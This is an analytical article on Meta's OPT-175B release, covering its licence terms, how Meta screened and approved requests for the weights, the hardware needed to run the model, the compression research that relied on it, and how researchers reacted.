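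Whether the licence covers a colleague who receives the weights from an approved researcher depends first on who the licensee is. A person can accept the contract individually or on behalf of an employer. If the university is the licensee, a colleague in the same department who works on its research is probably covered. A colleague is an outsider if the researcher accepted individually or if the colleague works at another institution. A researcher who gives the weights to an outsider must attach the licence and the notice, and whether the outsider may run the model depends on the unresolved meaning of "distribute". It would be safer to send the outsider to Meta. Alpa did this in its tutorial. Its software fetched the smaller models automatically, but users who wanted OPT-175B had to fill in Meta's request form.

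### The first LLaMA licence

In February 2023 Meta offered researchers LLaMA, its next family of language models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They had to request access and agree to a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* repeats the OPT contract almost word for word, with the same grant, list of banned purposes, extension to outputs, indemnity and termination rules. Both indemnity clauses even make the same drafting error, describing "High-Risk Use" as "defined below" when the definition comes earlier.

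Apart from the name in the copyright notice, the main change concerns export law. Meta removed the short reference to embargoed countries from clause 2(a) and added a longer clause, 2(e). The new clause forbids licensees from transferring the software to sanctioned people or places, using it for chemical, biological or missile technology where export law prohibits that, or disguising their location.

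Meta kept the wording on redistribution but this time restricted the whole model family to approved applicants. If anything, clause 2(e) supports the broader reading, that licensees could transfer the software to some people, because otherwise Meta would have had little need to forbid transfers to sanctioned people. But the clause may equally be standard export language that nobody compared with the rest of the contract.

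### Deterrence and enforcement

The developers of one model built on OPT-IML, a later version of OPT trained to follow instructions, limited it to noncommercial use and cited Meta's licence on its Hugging Face page. By contrast, *MiniLLM-OPT-6.7B* on Hugging Face, apparently derived from an OPT model, is tagged Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. A Ukrainian-language model on Hugging Face carries both Meta's copyright notice and an MIT tag. Clause 2(d) bans conflicting terms on Meta's software but, unlike clause 2(a), does not expressly mention derivatives. Inviting others to use a derivative commercially would still seem to breach clause 2(a).

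The contract also gave Meta grounds to sue in California, where clause 10 requires all disputes to be heard. Meta is not known to have done so over OPT. The nearest example concerns LLaMA, whose weights had spread beyond the approved applicants. On 20 March 2023 Meta (2023), through an agent, asked GitHub to remove a repository that it said hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and its copies, 403 in all.

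Meta based that notice on copyright and did not mention the licence. This was sensible, because copyright can bind people who never agreed to a contract, but it works only if copyright protects the weights. A GitHub user asked for a draft counterclaim arguing that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable. The same doubt applies to the OPT licence, which grants rights only "under Meta's copyright interests" and defines the software as programs, algorithms and code, without mentioning weights.

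To take legal action, Meta must also find out about a breach, which is difficult once the model runs on someone else's machines. The OPT licence does not require licensees to keep records, allow inspections, store the weights securely, report a theft or delete the weights when the licence ends.

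## How Meta screened applicants and whom it approved

The licence did not mention approval, so access to OPT-175B differed from access to the smaller models only because of how Meta handled a request form. On 26 July 2022, twelve weeks after it began taking requests, Meta AI explained how it ranked them. The May announcement had named the groups that could apply but gave no order of priority, so the earliest applicants may not have known what would count in their favour.

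### From the request form to the download link

Zhang and colleagues worded the invitation broadly. People in government or civil society only had to be "affiliated with" an organisation, so a policy officer at a ministry could apply without being a researcher. In companies, only people in research laboratories qualified. The invitation did not cover people without an affiliation, such as a hobbyist programmer or a scientist between jobs.

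The form had fields for the applicant's organisation or affiliation, the intended use of the model, previous related publications and an email address for the reply. It also reproduced the licence's grant of rights, so applicants could read the main terms before applying. It is unclear whether Meta also asked what hardware applicants had, where they would store the weights or who else could use them.

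Meta then gave high priority to applicants who did three things:

- provided links to their earlier publications;
- used an email address that matched an academic institution or an industry research laboratory;
- described their intended research in extensive detail.

Applicants had to meet all three criteria to get high priority. None was a formal requirement for access, and Meta AI did not explain how it ranked someone who met only two. It described the system as a way to roll out "initial access" gradually, which suggests it meant to reach lower-ranked applicants later.

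Meta also checked requests by hand to verify that the information in the form was consistent and accurate. Approved applicants received a link to download the model. Those who wanted to run it with Alpa's software had to convert the files to another format themselves first.

Meta AI did not disclose who did the manual check or what they looked up, so it is hard to judge how thorough it was. Meta AI wrote that it had screened "each request". If that means all 4,500 or so that had arrived by late July, the staff screened about 75 every working day. At ten minutes each, this would have taken one and a half full-time staff. A company of Meta's size could easily have staffed that, but ten minutes is not long enough to read an applicant's papers or telephone their department. If Meta screened only the requests it was about to approve, the number was closer to eleven a day, and staff could have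 checked each one more thoroughly.

### What the criteria could establish

A list of publications shows what field an applicant works in and whether they could plausibly carry out the research they propose. It also indicates that they have a professional reputation to lose if they misuse the weights. It is weak proof of identity, because anyone can paste in a link to another person's paper. If the paper prints its authors' email addresses, a screener could catch this by comparing them with the address on the form.

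First-time researchers were at a disadvantage here. First-year doctoral students usually have no papers, and neither do many engineers whose employers keep their work private. Investigators at campaign groups often publish reports rather than journal articles. Meta AI did not specify whether reports counted or how closely the publications had to relate to language models. A strict reading of "related" would have hurt the physicists and medical researchers whose projects Meta later advertised.

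The email address was probably the hardest of the three to fake. If Meta sent the download link to that address, only someone with access to an account at the institution could receive it. But an address does not show what its owner does there, or whether the institution knows about the request. Students and professors often have addresses on the same domain, and so do company employees in different jobs. Zhang and colleagues gave contact addresses on Meta's general corporate domain, so this check would not have distinguished Meta's researchers from its advertising sales staff. People also change jobs. When the OPT paper appeared, it listed some of its authors as having done the work while at Meta.

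This criterion fits badly with Meta's invitation to people from government and civil society, because an address at a ministry or a charity matches neither an academic institution nor an industry laboratory. A national research institute might pass as academic, but a data protection authority or a digital rights group would not, on any ordinary reading.

Part of the omission could be because some addresses are hard to verify. Anyone can register a domain and call it a charity, so an address there proves little by itself. But this doesn't explain the omission of government addresses, which are generally at least as easy to verify as university addresses. Perhaps Meta expected few such applicants and wrote its rules for the people it knew best.

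Meta could compare the use proposed in the research plan with the licence, and turn down someone who openly intended to build a customer service product or to test the model on intercepted messages. It could also compare the plan with the applicant's publications, and might look more closely if the two did not match. But the licence did not bind researchers to the plan they had submitted, and a person planning fraud could write a respectable proposal.

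Asking for extensive detail favours people used to writing grant applications and makes it harder to propose exploratory work, where a researcher wants to look inside a model before settling on a hypothesis. Applicants also had to show unpublished ideas to Meta, which does the same kind of research, and this may have discouraged some industry laboratories.

All three criteria are better at showing who an applicant is than how risky it would be to give them the weights. Knowing who recipients are gives some protection against anonymous misuse, since an identifiable researcher has more to lose, but less against carelessness. A well-published professor with a detailed plan could still leave the files on a poorly secured server, and nothing Meta described would have revealed this in advance.

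### Two applicants

Suppose a university lecturer has published three papers on toxic output from language models. She applies from her university address and proposes to retrain OPT-175B with two known methods for reducing toxicity, then measure the results with RealToxicityPrompts, the test Meta had used. A screener can find her on the department's website and see that her papers fit her plan. The licence permits the work. She meets all three criteria and goes to the front of the queue, though she may later find that her department lacks the machines to run the model.

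The second applicant is an analyst at a charity that tracks online abuse of politicians. She wants to know how easily OPT-175B could produce abusive messages in bulk, and whether the charity's detection tools would catch them. Meta had given this sort of outside research on harm as a reason for sharing the weights. She is eligible because she works for a civil-society organisation.

Her plan is as detailed as the lecturer's, so it meets that criterion. She has written two reports for the charity's website but no academic papers, so she meets the publication criterion only if Meta counts those reports as publications. Her email address fails the email criterion regardless of what she writes in the form. A screener could confirm from public records that the charity exists and that she works there, but this would only show that her request was accurate. The request could pass the manual check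 and still wait behind requests from every lecturer with a few publications.

Meta might also be more suspicious of her. Both women intend to make the model produce offensive text, but the lecturer's papers make her reason obvious. From someone without such a record, a plan to generate abuse of politicians looks much like the misuse Meta wanted to prevent.

The analyst would probably do best to find a university partner who could apply instead. The study could then go ahead, though on the partner's timetable and machines. The licence's wording on distribution leaves it unclear whether the partner could lawfully pass the weights to the charity.

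### The figures of 26 July 2022

By 26 July, 84 days after the announcement, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested OPT-175B. Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, an average of about 56 a week. Meta AI gave approximate numbers for only two types of recipient, leaving many of the 668 unaccounted for.

| Recipients | Number | Share of all 668 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | About 300 | 45% |
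| Industry research laboratories | About 80 | 12% |
| All others | About 288 | 43% |

The remainder is approximate because it depends on approximate counts of universities and laboratories. If Meta rounded the universities to the nearest 50 and the laboratories to the nearest 10, the remainder could be between about 258 and 318, or 39% to 48% of the total. Meta AI called these recipients "other entities" in a one-line summary of the July post, which is the closest thing to a description of them.

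The number of recipients outside universities and industry laboratories is surprisingly large, given that the email criterion named only academic institutions and industry laboratories. Meta may have counted research institutes and teaching hospitals as academic institutions but not as universities. In that case all 288 could have met the criterion, and perhaps no ministry or charity received the weights. Alternatively, Meta may have approved many applicants who lacked high priority, including some from government and civil society. The criteria would then have delayed these groups much less than their wording suggests. Meta may also have counted some individuals as entities. The published figures are compatible with any of these explanations, or with a mixture.

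Meta AI's figures don't give an acceptance rate, because the 4,500 requests came from "individuals and institutions" while the 668 approvals went to "entities", a term Meta did not define. Dividing 668 by 4,500 gives about 15%, but the actual rate would be higher if Meta counted several successful applicants from one university as a single entity. With an average of three successful applicants per entity, for example, Meta would have approved about 2,000 of the 4,500 requesters, or 45%.

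Many requests may also have been awaiting a decision, and an acceptance rate should exclude those. Even if each entity accounted for only one request, the rate would be 30% if half of the 4,500 were still pending. As long as each approved entity had made at least one request, 15% is roughly the lowest share of requests that Meta could have approved by that date, and Meta had not necessarily refused the other 85%.

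The backlog was still large compared with the pace of approvals. If each of the remaining requesters, about 3,800 people, had needed a separate approval, Meta would have taken another 69 weeks at its average rate so far, until November 2023, to reach them all, even with no new requests. Approving several people from one institution together would have shortened this considerably. But if Meta always handled other applicants first, those with low priority could in effect be refused without ever being told.

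The number of countries is also of limited use because Meta AI published no breakdown of recipients by country. The average was fewer than 14 per country, but half the recipients could have been in the United States, with only one in each of many other countries. Researchers in poorer countries perhaps had the most to gain from weights they could not have afforded to train, and the number of countries doesn't show how many of them got access.

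Meta also did not publish:

- how many requests it had refused and how many were still pending;
- how long applicants waited, whether typically or at worst;
- how many recipients worked in government or civil society;
- the names of the recipients;
- how many people at each approved entity could use the weights.

Without the first two items, nobody outside Meta can calculate how selective the process was or compare how Meta treated high-priority applicants with how it treated everyone else. A count of recipients in government and civil society would have been the simplest check on whether the release was bringing in the wider range of voices Meta had hoped for.

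Meta had a better reason to withhold individual researchers' names, since they may not have wanted the public to know what they were working on. Naming their institutions would have been less intrusive and still useful. A researcher who could not get the weights, or had nowhere to run them, could have looked for a nearby group with the weights and the hardware. Someone who doubted a published result could have asked another recipient to repeat the experiment. Meta could have published the number of refusals and the average wait without compromising anyone's privacy.

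### What applicants wanted to do with the model

Meta AI's July post, "Applications of Meta's OPT-175B", gives eleven examples of tasks that researchers proposed in their requests for access. It reports no results, and some of the work may never have begun.

Five of them concern science and mathematics:

- answering scientific questions;
- proving lemmas and theorems;
- finding ideas for practical research in quantum physics;
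- designing proteins;
- generating quantum "games", a name for interactive proof systems, in which one party tests another's claims by questioning it.

A sixth was classification and prediction with data from clinical warehouses, the databases where hospitals collect patient records. Downloadable weights suit this use because a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company's servers could still run a model on its own machines.

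Another was new algorithms for compression. A program that can predict which words are likely to come next can store text in less space, because it needs fewer bits to record those words. A language model like OPT-175B can supply the predictions. Translation for languages with little available text was a less obvious fit, since Meta had trained the model mostly on English.

The remaining three examples are moderating online platforms, analysing bias in survey interview research, and interpreting "other modalities" through language. The last presumably means using a language model to help explain systems that handle images or sound. These three come closest to the research on harm that Meta stressed in its announcement.

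Platform moderation addresses harm by finding harmful posts that people write, so using OPT-175B for it would not make the model itself less toxic. OPT-175B had shown some promise for moderation because it recognised hate speech better than davinci. Given a few worked examples and a choice of three answers, OPT-175B had an F1 score of 0.812 and davinci 0.672. F1 rewards catching hateful statements without flagging harmless ones, and a perfect score is 1.

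The example about survey interviews could mean using OPT-175B to find bias in interviews or studying how the model's own bias affects such research, but the brief wording fits the first reading better. The work on other modalities also seems to use OPT-175B as a tool for studying something else. So none of the eleven examples is clearly a study of harm caused by the model itself, though a generous count would include the ones on moderation and survey bias.

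Meta AI's list is only weak evidence about the requests as a whole. The company introduced it with "such as" and probably chose examples that would impress readers; protein design and quantum physics also appear in the title. Dozens of applicants may have proposed routine measurements of toxicity that seemed too dull to mention. Still, harm research had been central to Meta's case for sharing the weights, so the company would probably have mentioned it prominently if many applicants had proposed it. The studies that recipients later published are a better guide to what they did.

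Under its third criterion, Meta favored applicants who described their intended research in detail, so by July it had at least hundreds of these descriptions. It could easily have published a table of approved projects by topic, which would have shown how much of the access went to work on toxicity, bias or robustness without identifying any applicant.

The variety of projects also suggests that Meta did not select applicants narrowly by purpose. Under the criteria it described, Meta favored more detailed plans and did not distinguish between a plan to reduce toxic output and one to design proteins. This served its aim of supporting research in general, but giving priority to plans that studied the model's dangers would have been a more direct way to learn about them before wider release.

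### Requests after July 2022

The figures of 26 July cover only the first twelve weeks of a process that stayed open much longer, and no later total of requests or approvals is known. Statements that 668 institutions had access to OPT-175B could be accurate only for that date, and "institutions" is a guess at what Meta meant by "entities".

On 15 June 2023, a user opened an issue called "Access request for opt-175b" in the metaseq repository on facebookresearch, Meta's research account on GitHub. The user had completed the form more than a week earlier with an email address at Nanjing University in China, but had received no reply or acknowledgement. The user supposed that Meta was handling many inquiries.

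A university address was one of the criteria for priority, and this applicant had one. Whether they also had publications or a detailed plan is unknown. A week is a reasonable wait for a manual check. The lack of any acknowledgement was a bigger problem, because the applicant could not tell whether the process was slow or nobody was reading the form any more. Meta could have sent an automatic confirmation with almost no effort.

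The issue was still open in the repository in January 2024, when another user added a question. The words "Further information is requested" beside it are GitHub's standard description of the "question" label, not a reply from Meta, and they also appear beside questions about how to train the smaller models. Meta could have replied to the applicant by email without closing the issue, so the fact that it remained open does not prove that the request failed.

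One complaint is also too little evidence to judge how most applicants fared. Those who received a link had little reason to write about the form in public, while someone left waiting had few other places to ask. In April 2023, a user asked on the same list how to convert OPT-175B's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to Hugging Face's format. This is weak evidence that other people were working with the largest model that year, but it doesn't show when, or even whether, this user had received the weights.

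It is therefore uncertain when Meta stopped answering requests. By June 2023 it had been offering researchers LLaMA for about four months, and its staff may have had little time for applications to use an older model. There is no known notice that the OPT-175B process had closed, and the applicant from Nanjing had still been able to submit the form.

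## What researchers needed to run the model, and what they learned from it

Approved researchers received the model's files, but running OPT-175B in its original form required at least 350 gigabytes of GPU memory. In 2022 that meant five of NVIDIA's largest A100 GPUs, or a larger number of older GPUs.

### The memory calculation

OPT-175B stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes up 2 bytes. The weights alone therefore need:

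175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 gigabytes

Some papers give 325 or 326 gigabytes for a model of this size because they use units based on 1,024 instead of 1,000. The smaller models need much less.

| Model | Weights | A100s (80 GB each) | V100s (32 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 60 GB | 1 | 2 |
| OPT-66B | 132 GB | 2 | 5 |
| OPT-175B | 350 GB | 5 | 11 |

These minimum GPU counts leave out working memory. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. For OPT-175B, these results take up about 4.7 megabytes per token, or nearly 10 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens, the length Meta used in training.

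Working memory also grows with the number of texts the model handles at once. In *FlexGen*, Sheng, Zheng and colleagues (2023) considered a batch of 512 prompts, each 512 tokens long with a 32-token answer. The intermediate results would take 1.2 terabytes, 3.8 times as much as the weights. A group with thousands of test questions therefore had to find more memory or work through them in small batches.

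In its announcement, Meta AI advertised code that could run OPT-175B on "only 16 NVIDIA V100 GPUs", without specifying their memory. NVIDIA sold the V100 with either 16 or 32 gigabytes, and the model's weights take up 350. Sixteen of the 32-gigabyte GPUs provide 512 gigabytes, which leaves 162 for working memory, but the same number of 16-gigabyte GPUs provide 256, which is not enough to hold the weights. The Alpa project calculated that a group using the 16-gigabyte version would need 22 GPUs, which would leave 2 gigabytes to spare. The example in Alpa's setup guide uses 32 of these smaller GPUs, rented from Amazon.

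Preparing the files also required a large machine. Meta supplied the weights in 992 pieces, the same number as the GPUs it had used for training. Merging them for use with Alpa's software briefly required 700 gigabytes of RAM, and the full conversion took about an hour.

Retraining OPT-175B required far more memory than running it. Zhang and colleagues used a training method that stores two extra 4-byte numbers per parameter. The weight takes another 2 bytes, and the correction computed at each step probably takes 2 more, which makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 2.1 terabytes in total. Retraining the whole model this way would have required at least 27 A100s. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need less memory.

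### Who could afford it

Joelle Pineau, director of Meta AI Research Labs, expected researchers to use OPT-175B to build translation systems and chatbots "on a relatively modest compute budget", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*. Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence told the magazine that he would love to use the model but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure" to run it, according to *GPT-Free*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

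Pineau was comparing the cost of running the model with the cost of training one from scratch. Sixteen GPUs are modest beside the 992 that Meta used for two months. Sap was comparing the hardware required with what laboratories owned, which is the better guide to who could benefit from the release. But he gave an impression rather than a count, and a group could rent machines for a short experiment, as Alpa's example shows.

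Meta AI published no figures on how many of the 668 approved entities managed to run the model. Some may have had the weights but been unable to use them.

### Compression with GPTQ

By the end of October 2022, researchers had reduced the requirement from five A100s to one. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, did this through quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 different values, while a 3-bit weight can take only eight. The memory needed falls in proportion:

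175 billion × 3 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 66 gigabytes

The simplest way to quantise a model is to round every weight to the nearest permitted value. In tests by Frantar and colleagues, doing this at 3 bits ruined OPT-175B, raising its perplexity from 8.34 to about 7,300. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

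GPTQ also rounds the weights, but it compensates for each error as it goes:

1. It loads one of the model's 96 layers into the GPU, so the GPU never has to hold the whole model.
2. It runs 128 passages of ordinary web text through that layer and records the inputs that the weights receive.
3. It rounds the weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded, to cancel as much of the error as possible.
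4. It runs the passages through the compressed layer and uses the results as inputs for the next one. Each layer is therefore fitted to the slightly altered inputs it will receive in use.

In mathematical terms, if W is the original table of weights in part of a layer and X holds the recorded inputs, GPTQ looks for a rounded table Ŵ that makes this error small:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

What counts is therefore the change in the layer's output, and individual weights may move a long way from their original values. Suppose two inputs are always equal and their weights are 0.3 and 0.5. If the first weight rounds to 0, raising the second to 0.8 leaves the output unchanged. In general, after rounding a weight w, GPTQ changes the remaining weights in its row by:

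δ = −(w − round(w)) / [H⁻¹]ww × (H⁻¹)w, where H = 2XXᵀ

The matrix H records which inputs tend to rise and fall together. [H⁻¹]ww is the diagonal entry for w in its inverse, and (H⁻¹)w is the corresponding column.

An earlier method used the same correction but chose a separate rounding order for each row, so it had to update the inverse matrix for every weight. Frantar and colleagues found that the order hardly matters in large layers. GPTQ therefore rounds all rows in the same order and updates the matrix only once per column. Compressing OPT-175B took 4.2 hours on one A100.

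| Bits per weight | Perplexity, simple rounding | Perplexity, GPTQ | Accuracy on LAMBADA, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 8.34 | 8.34 | 75.6% |
| 4 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 76.8% |
| 3 | about 7,300 | 8.68 | 76.2% |

LAMBADA is a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The compressed models' slightly higher scores are probably noise.

The researchers calculated that the 3-bit model took up about 63 gigabytes, plus 9 for the intermediate results of one long text, so it fitted on a single 80-gigabyte A100. It also ran on two A6000s, a cheaper GPU, at 130 milliseconds per token, while the original needed eight A6000s and took 589 milliseconds. Even at 3 bits, OPT-175B predicted text better than the uncompressed OPT-66B, which had a perplexity of 9.34 and took up twice the memory.

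These results required the real weights, because a model with random weights has no accuracy to preserve. Frantar and colleagues did not test how compression affects bias and recommended that others do so. A researcher who measured stereotypes in a 3-bit copy therefore could not assume that the original would get the same score.

### SmoothQuant, SparseGPT and FlexGen

Three other projects lowered the cost in different ways.

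| Method | What it does | Hardware reported for OPT-175B | Weights used |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | Stores weights and activations in 8 bits | 4 A100s instead of 8 | Real |
| SparseGPT | Removes half or more of the weights | 1 A100 to carry out the removal | Real |
| FlexGen | Moves data between GPU, main memory and disk | One 16 GB GPU, 208 GB of main memory, a 1.5 TB disk | Real for accuracy, dummy for speed |

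SmoothQuant also compresses the activations, which makes the arithmetic faster. In large models, a few activations are about 100 times bigger than the rest. An 8-bit scale wide enough for them leaves almost no precision for the others. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *SmoothQuant* that these outliers always occur in the same channels, or positions. They divided each channel's activations by a suitable number and multiplied the matching weights by the same number, which left the layer's output unchanged. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 66.9% to 66.8%, compared with 35.5% for a basic 8-bit method.

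In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) set half of the model's weights to zero in about four hours. As in GPTQ, they adjusted the remaining weights to compensate. Perplexity improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21, though they thought the gain was specific to the test text. Removing the smallest weights without this adjustment began to seriously damage the model once more than a tenth were gone. The method also works well with quantisation. Storing the remaining half of the weights at 4 bits each, plus one bit per original weight to mark which were kept, takes an average of 3 bits per original weight. This version had a perplexity of 8.29, better than the 8.68 of GPTQ's 3-bit model, which is the same size.

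FlexGen was meant for people with a single cheap GPU. A machine with one such GPU has to fetch the weights from main memory or disk, layer by layer, for every token. Sheng and colleagues applied each layer to many prompts before fetching the next, and compressed each weight to 4 bits so that the model fit in main memory. With a batch of 144 prompts, the system produced 1.12 tokens per second, against 0.01 for earlier software on the same machine. But each answer grew by only about one token every two minutes, and the batch took more than an hour, which was too slow for conversation but acceptable for a long test run overnight.

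The speed tests in FlexGen used dummy weights, since the values of the weights do not affect how fast a computer multiplies them. Researchers could run these tests without applying to Meta. The accuracy tests used the real weights, and 4-bit compression lowered OPT-175B's LAMBADA score only from 75.8% to 75.6%.

### Alpa's public website

People without approval or GPUs could still use OPT-175B through Alpa's website, which was free and had no limit on use. Alpa explicitly invited amateurs to use it. The service was still available in February 2023, according to Alpa's GitHub page at the time.

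The site solved part of the problem Sap had described, but it was a poor research tool. Visitors could change only three settings, and the site chose words partly at random, so the same prompt gave different answers each time. Alpa was planning an API with more options. Visitors could collect examples of offensive text but could not read the model's activations or retrain it.

Alpa's website also weakened Meta's argument about misuse. Meta screened people who wanted the weights, but Alpa, which had them, let anyone get the model's output without safety measures. Alpa could have blocked abusive visitors or closed the site, so it had most of the remaining control over the model's output.

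Meta evidently knew about Alpa's work. The introduction to its metaseq code, reproduced in *Metaseq*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, recommended Alpa for running OPT-175B and linked to the setup guide, which linked to the public demonstration. Meta may have regarded the demonstration site as research, or considered access to the model's generated text much less risky than access to its weights. If it took the second view, screening was meant to prevent only misuse that requires the weights, such as retraining the model for propaganda or running it where nobody can monitor it.

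### Stanford's evaluation

The broadest outside test of OPT-175B came from Stanford University in November 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 models from 12 organisations. Developers had previously chosen their own tests, so on average each model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's main tasks. HELM raised this average to 96%.

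HELM has 16 main tasks, including question answering, summarisation and detecting toxic comments. Where possible, the researchers measured seven things on each: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They gave every model the same prompts with five worked examples. Another 26 tasks covered narrower subjects, such as disinformation and copyright.

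Percy Liang and colleagues grouped OPT-175B with the open models in their evaluation, even though Meta required an application for access. They used about 19,500 GPU hours on the open models and spent $38,001 on commercial APIs, which suggests that they or a partner ran OPT-175B from a copy of the weights. Liang and Rishi Bommasani, who led the evaluation, were well placed to get a copy, since Meta's researchers had thanked them, among others, for advice on responsible release.

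The open models were less accurate than the best closed and commercial ones on all the main tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, was the most accurate. Liang and colleagues credited OPT-175B, BLOOM and the Chinese GLM-130B with greatly narrowing the gap within a year. OPT-175B had not been trained to follow instructions, so its lower accuracy than text-davinci-002 does not show that Meta had copied the original GPT-3 badly.

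OPT-175B's clearest weakness was with dialect. It predicted a collection of Twitter messages more accurately than any of the other models, but it needed 1.506 bits per byte for messages in White English and 2.114, about 40% more, for those in African American English (lower is better). All the models showed a similar gap. OPT-175B may have done well overall because Meta had trained it on Reddit comments, which resemble tweets more than books or news do, but HELM did not test this.

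In Stanford's HELM evaluation, bias and toxicity in the models' answers were low on average across the main tasks and differed little between models. Meta had found OPT-175B more toxic than its rivals, but under different conditions, having the model continue sentences that were often already offensive. Stanford's averages come largely from ordinary tasks such as answering questions and summarising news, where a model has little occasion to be abusive. OPT-175B could therefore have a low average toxicity score in HELM and still respond badly to provocation.

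### Inside the model

The compression studies also produced findings about how OPT-175B works, which no ordinary API could have provided. For example, the outliers that Xiao and colleagues describe show that the whole model depends on values in a small number of channels. If a compression method represents the other channels less precisely to accommodate those values, the model's answers become near-random guesses.

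Sheng and colleagues restricted OPT-175B's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. At each step, the model could use only the 10% of earlier tokens to which it gave the most attention. In a version whose weights were already compressed to 4 bits, this changed neither the LAMBADA score, which stayed at 75.6%, nor the perplexity. On these two tests, at least, most of the earlier text contributed almost nothing to any single prediction.

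Frantar and Alistarh found that the last third of the layers was the most sensitive to losing weights. They removed half of the weights from two thirds of the model, varying which third they left intact, and accuracy was highest when they left the last third intact. They saw the same pattern in BLOOM, so it is probably not specific to OPT.

### Whether the research needed the largest model

Most of these findings also appear in smaller models, whose weights anyone could download. The table shows each score for OPT-66B and OPT-175B before and after the change.

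| Change | Measure | OPT-66B | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weights removed (SparseGPT) | Perplexity | 9.34 to 9.32 | 8.35 to 8.21 |
| 4 bits per weight (GPTQ) | Perplexity | 9.34 to 9.55 | 8.34 to 8.37 |
| 3 bits per weight (GPTQ) | Perplexity | 9.34 to 14.16 | 8.34 to 8.68 |
| Basic 8-bit activations | Average accuracy, four tasks | 69.5% to 32.9% | 71.6% to 31.7% |

Xiao and colleagues could have discovered and solved the outlier problem without Meta's approval, because basic 8-bit methods already failed on OPT-6.7B, where accuracy fell from 64.9% to 42.5%, and their method, SmoothQuant, worked on every size. SparseGPT's main result holds just as well for OPT-66B. FlexGen's accuracy tests gave nearly the same results for OPT-30B as for OPT-175B.

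GPTQ makes the best case for access to OPT-175B. Its 3-bit compression worked on that model, but a researcher with only the open models might have concluded that the method fails in very large ones, because it worked fairly well at 30 billion parameters (perplexity rose from 9.56 to 10.27) and badly at 66 billion. Frantar and colleagues traced the poor result to OPT-66B itself, which has many "dead" units in its early layers that may make it harder to compress, so it was an unreliable stand-in for OPT-175B.

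However, researchers soon had an alternative in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download from July 2022. All four compression papers appeared after that date, and three of them also tested BLOOM. GPTQ compressed it to 3 bits with a similar loss (8.11 to 8.64). But BLOOM was an imperfect substitute. The basic 8-bit method that severely degraded OPT-175B lowered BLOOM's score by only four percentage points, so a study of BLOOM alone would have underestimated the outlier problem. The BLOOM models that Frantar and colleagues tested also included none between 7.1 billion and 176 billion parameters, which makes them less useful for studying how behaviour changes with size.

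HELM compared particular models, so it needed OPT-175B itself, but approved researchers did not need to hold the weights. Stanford ran the same tasks on commercial models through APIs. A hosted version of OPT-175B that returned probabilities as well as text would have been enough and would have spared Stanford the work of running the model.

The restricted weights were therefore most useful for checking whether patterns in smaller models held at full size. None of these five projects retrained OPT-175B to make it less harmful, although research on reducing harm had been one of Meta's main reasons for sharing it. Other recipients may have done so, but the memory needed for retraining would have kept many from trying.

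### OPT as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Research on compression has largely moved on to newer models, but it still uses methods that researchers developed on OPT, such as SparseGPT and GPTQ, which takes part of its name from OPT. *OPTIMA*, a December 2025 paper on removing weights, reports its main results for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and compares its method with SparseGPT, among others.

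One paper is weak evidence about a whole field, and others may well still use the small OPT models, since they are free and come in many sizes. OPT-175B is much less useful as a baseline in 2026 because it is expensive to run and newer open models are far more capable. Meta has also stopped maintaining the code. According to Ecosyste.ms, it last changed metaseq in April 2024 and has since archived the repository.

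## How researchers and critics judged the release

Most of the published reactions to OPT-175B date from May 2022, before anyone outside Meta had much time to work with the weights. Almost everyone who commented on the logbook praised it. Commentators disagreed about the weights, which some thought Meta had restricted too much and others too little.

### Praise for the transparency

MIT Technology Review's *Meta has built a massive new language AI* (2022) quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington who often criticises the way companies build language models. She applauded Meta's transparency. Thomas Wolf, chief scientist at Hugging Face, called the release "a great move" and said that the more open models there were, the better. Wolf had a stake in the matter because his company was behind BigScience, which was about to publish its own model. Bender had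 no such stake, but her praise for what Meta disclosed does not imply that she approved of the model or of how Meta chose who received it.

Sameer Singh, who works on language models at the University of California, Irvine, told IEEE Spectrum that the training notes might end up more useful to researchers than the model itself. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 294*, also thought the training record was the best part of the release. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops language models.)

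Some evidence supports Singh's view. *BloombergGPT* (2023), the paper on Bloomberg's language model for finance, names OPT's logbook among the "crucial enablers" of the work. The licence barred Bloomberg from putting OPT's weights into a product, but Bloomberg was free to learn from the logbook. However, the paper gives the same credit to published work on GPT-3, PaLM and other closed models, and the compression studies needed OPT's weights. Still, if Singh was even partly right, applicants whom Meta turned down lost less than they may have thought, because the logbook was free to everyone.

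The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made the fullest argument for the release in *In the Name of Openness* (2022). He observed that anyone could pay to build on GPT-3, but only OpenAI and Microsoft could examine it. With OPT-175B, approved researchers could examine the model, but no outside company could sell it. He preferred this arrangement because he argued that nobody can keep a technology secret forever, so it is better to study it and learn how to regulate it. An opponent could agree that secrecy eventually fails and still want to delay access by a few years. Giansiracusa's argument depends on what was still a guess in May 2022, that early study would reduce harm faster than early access would add to it.

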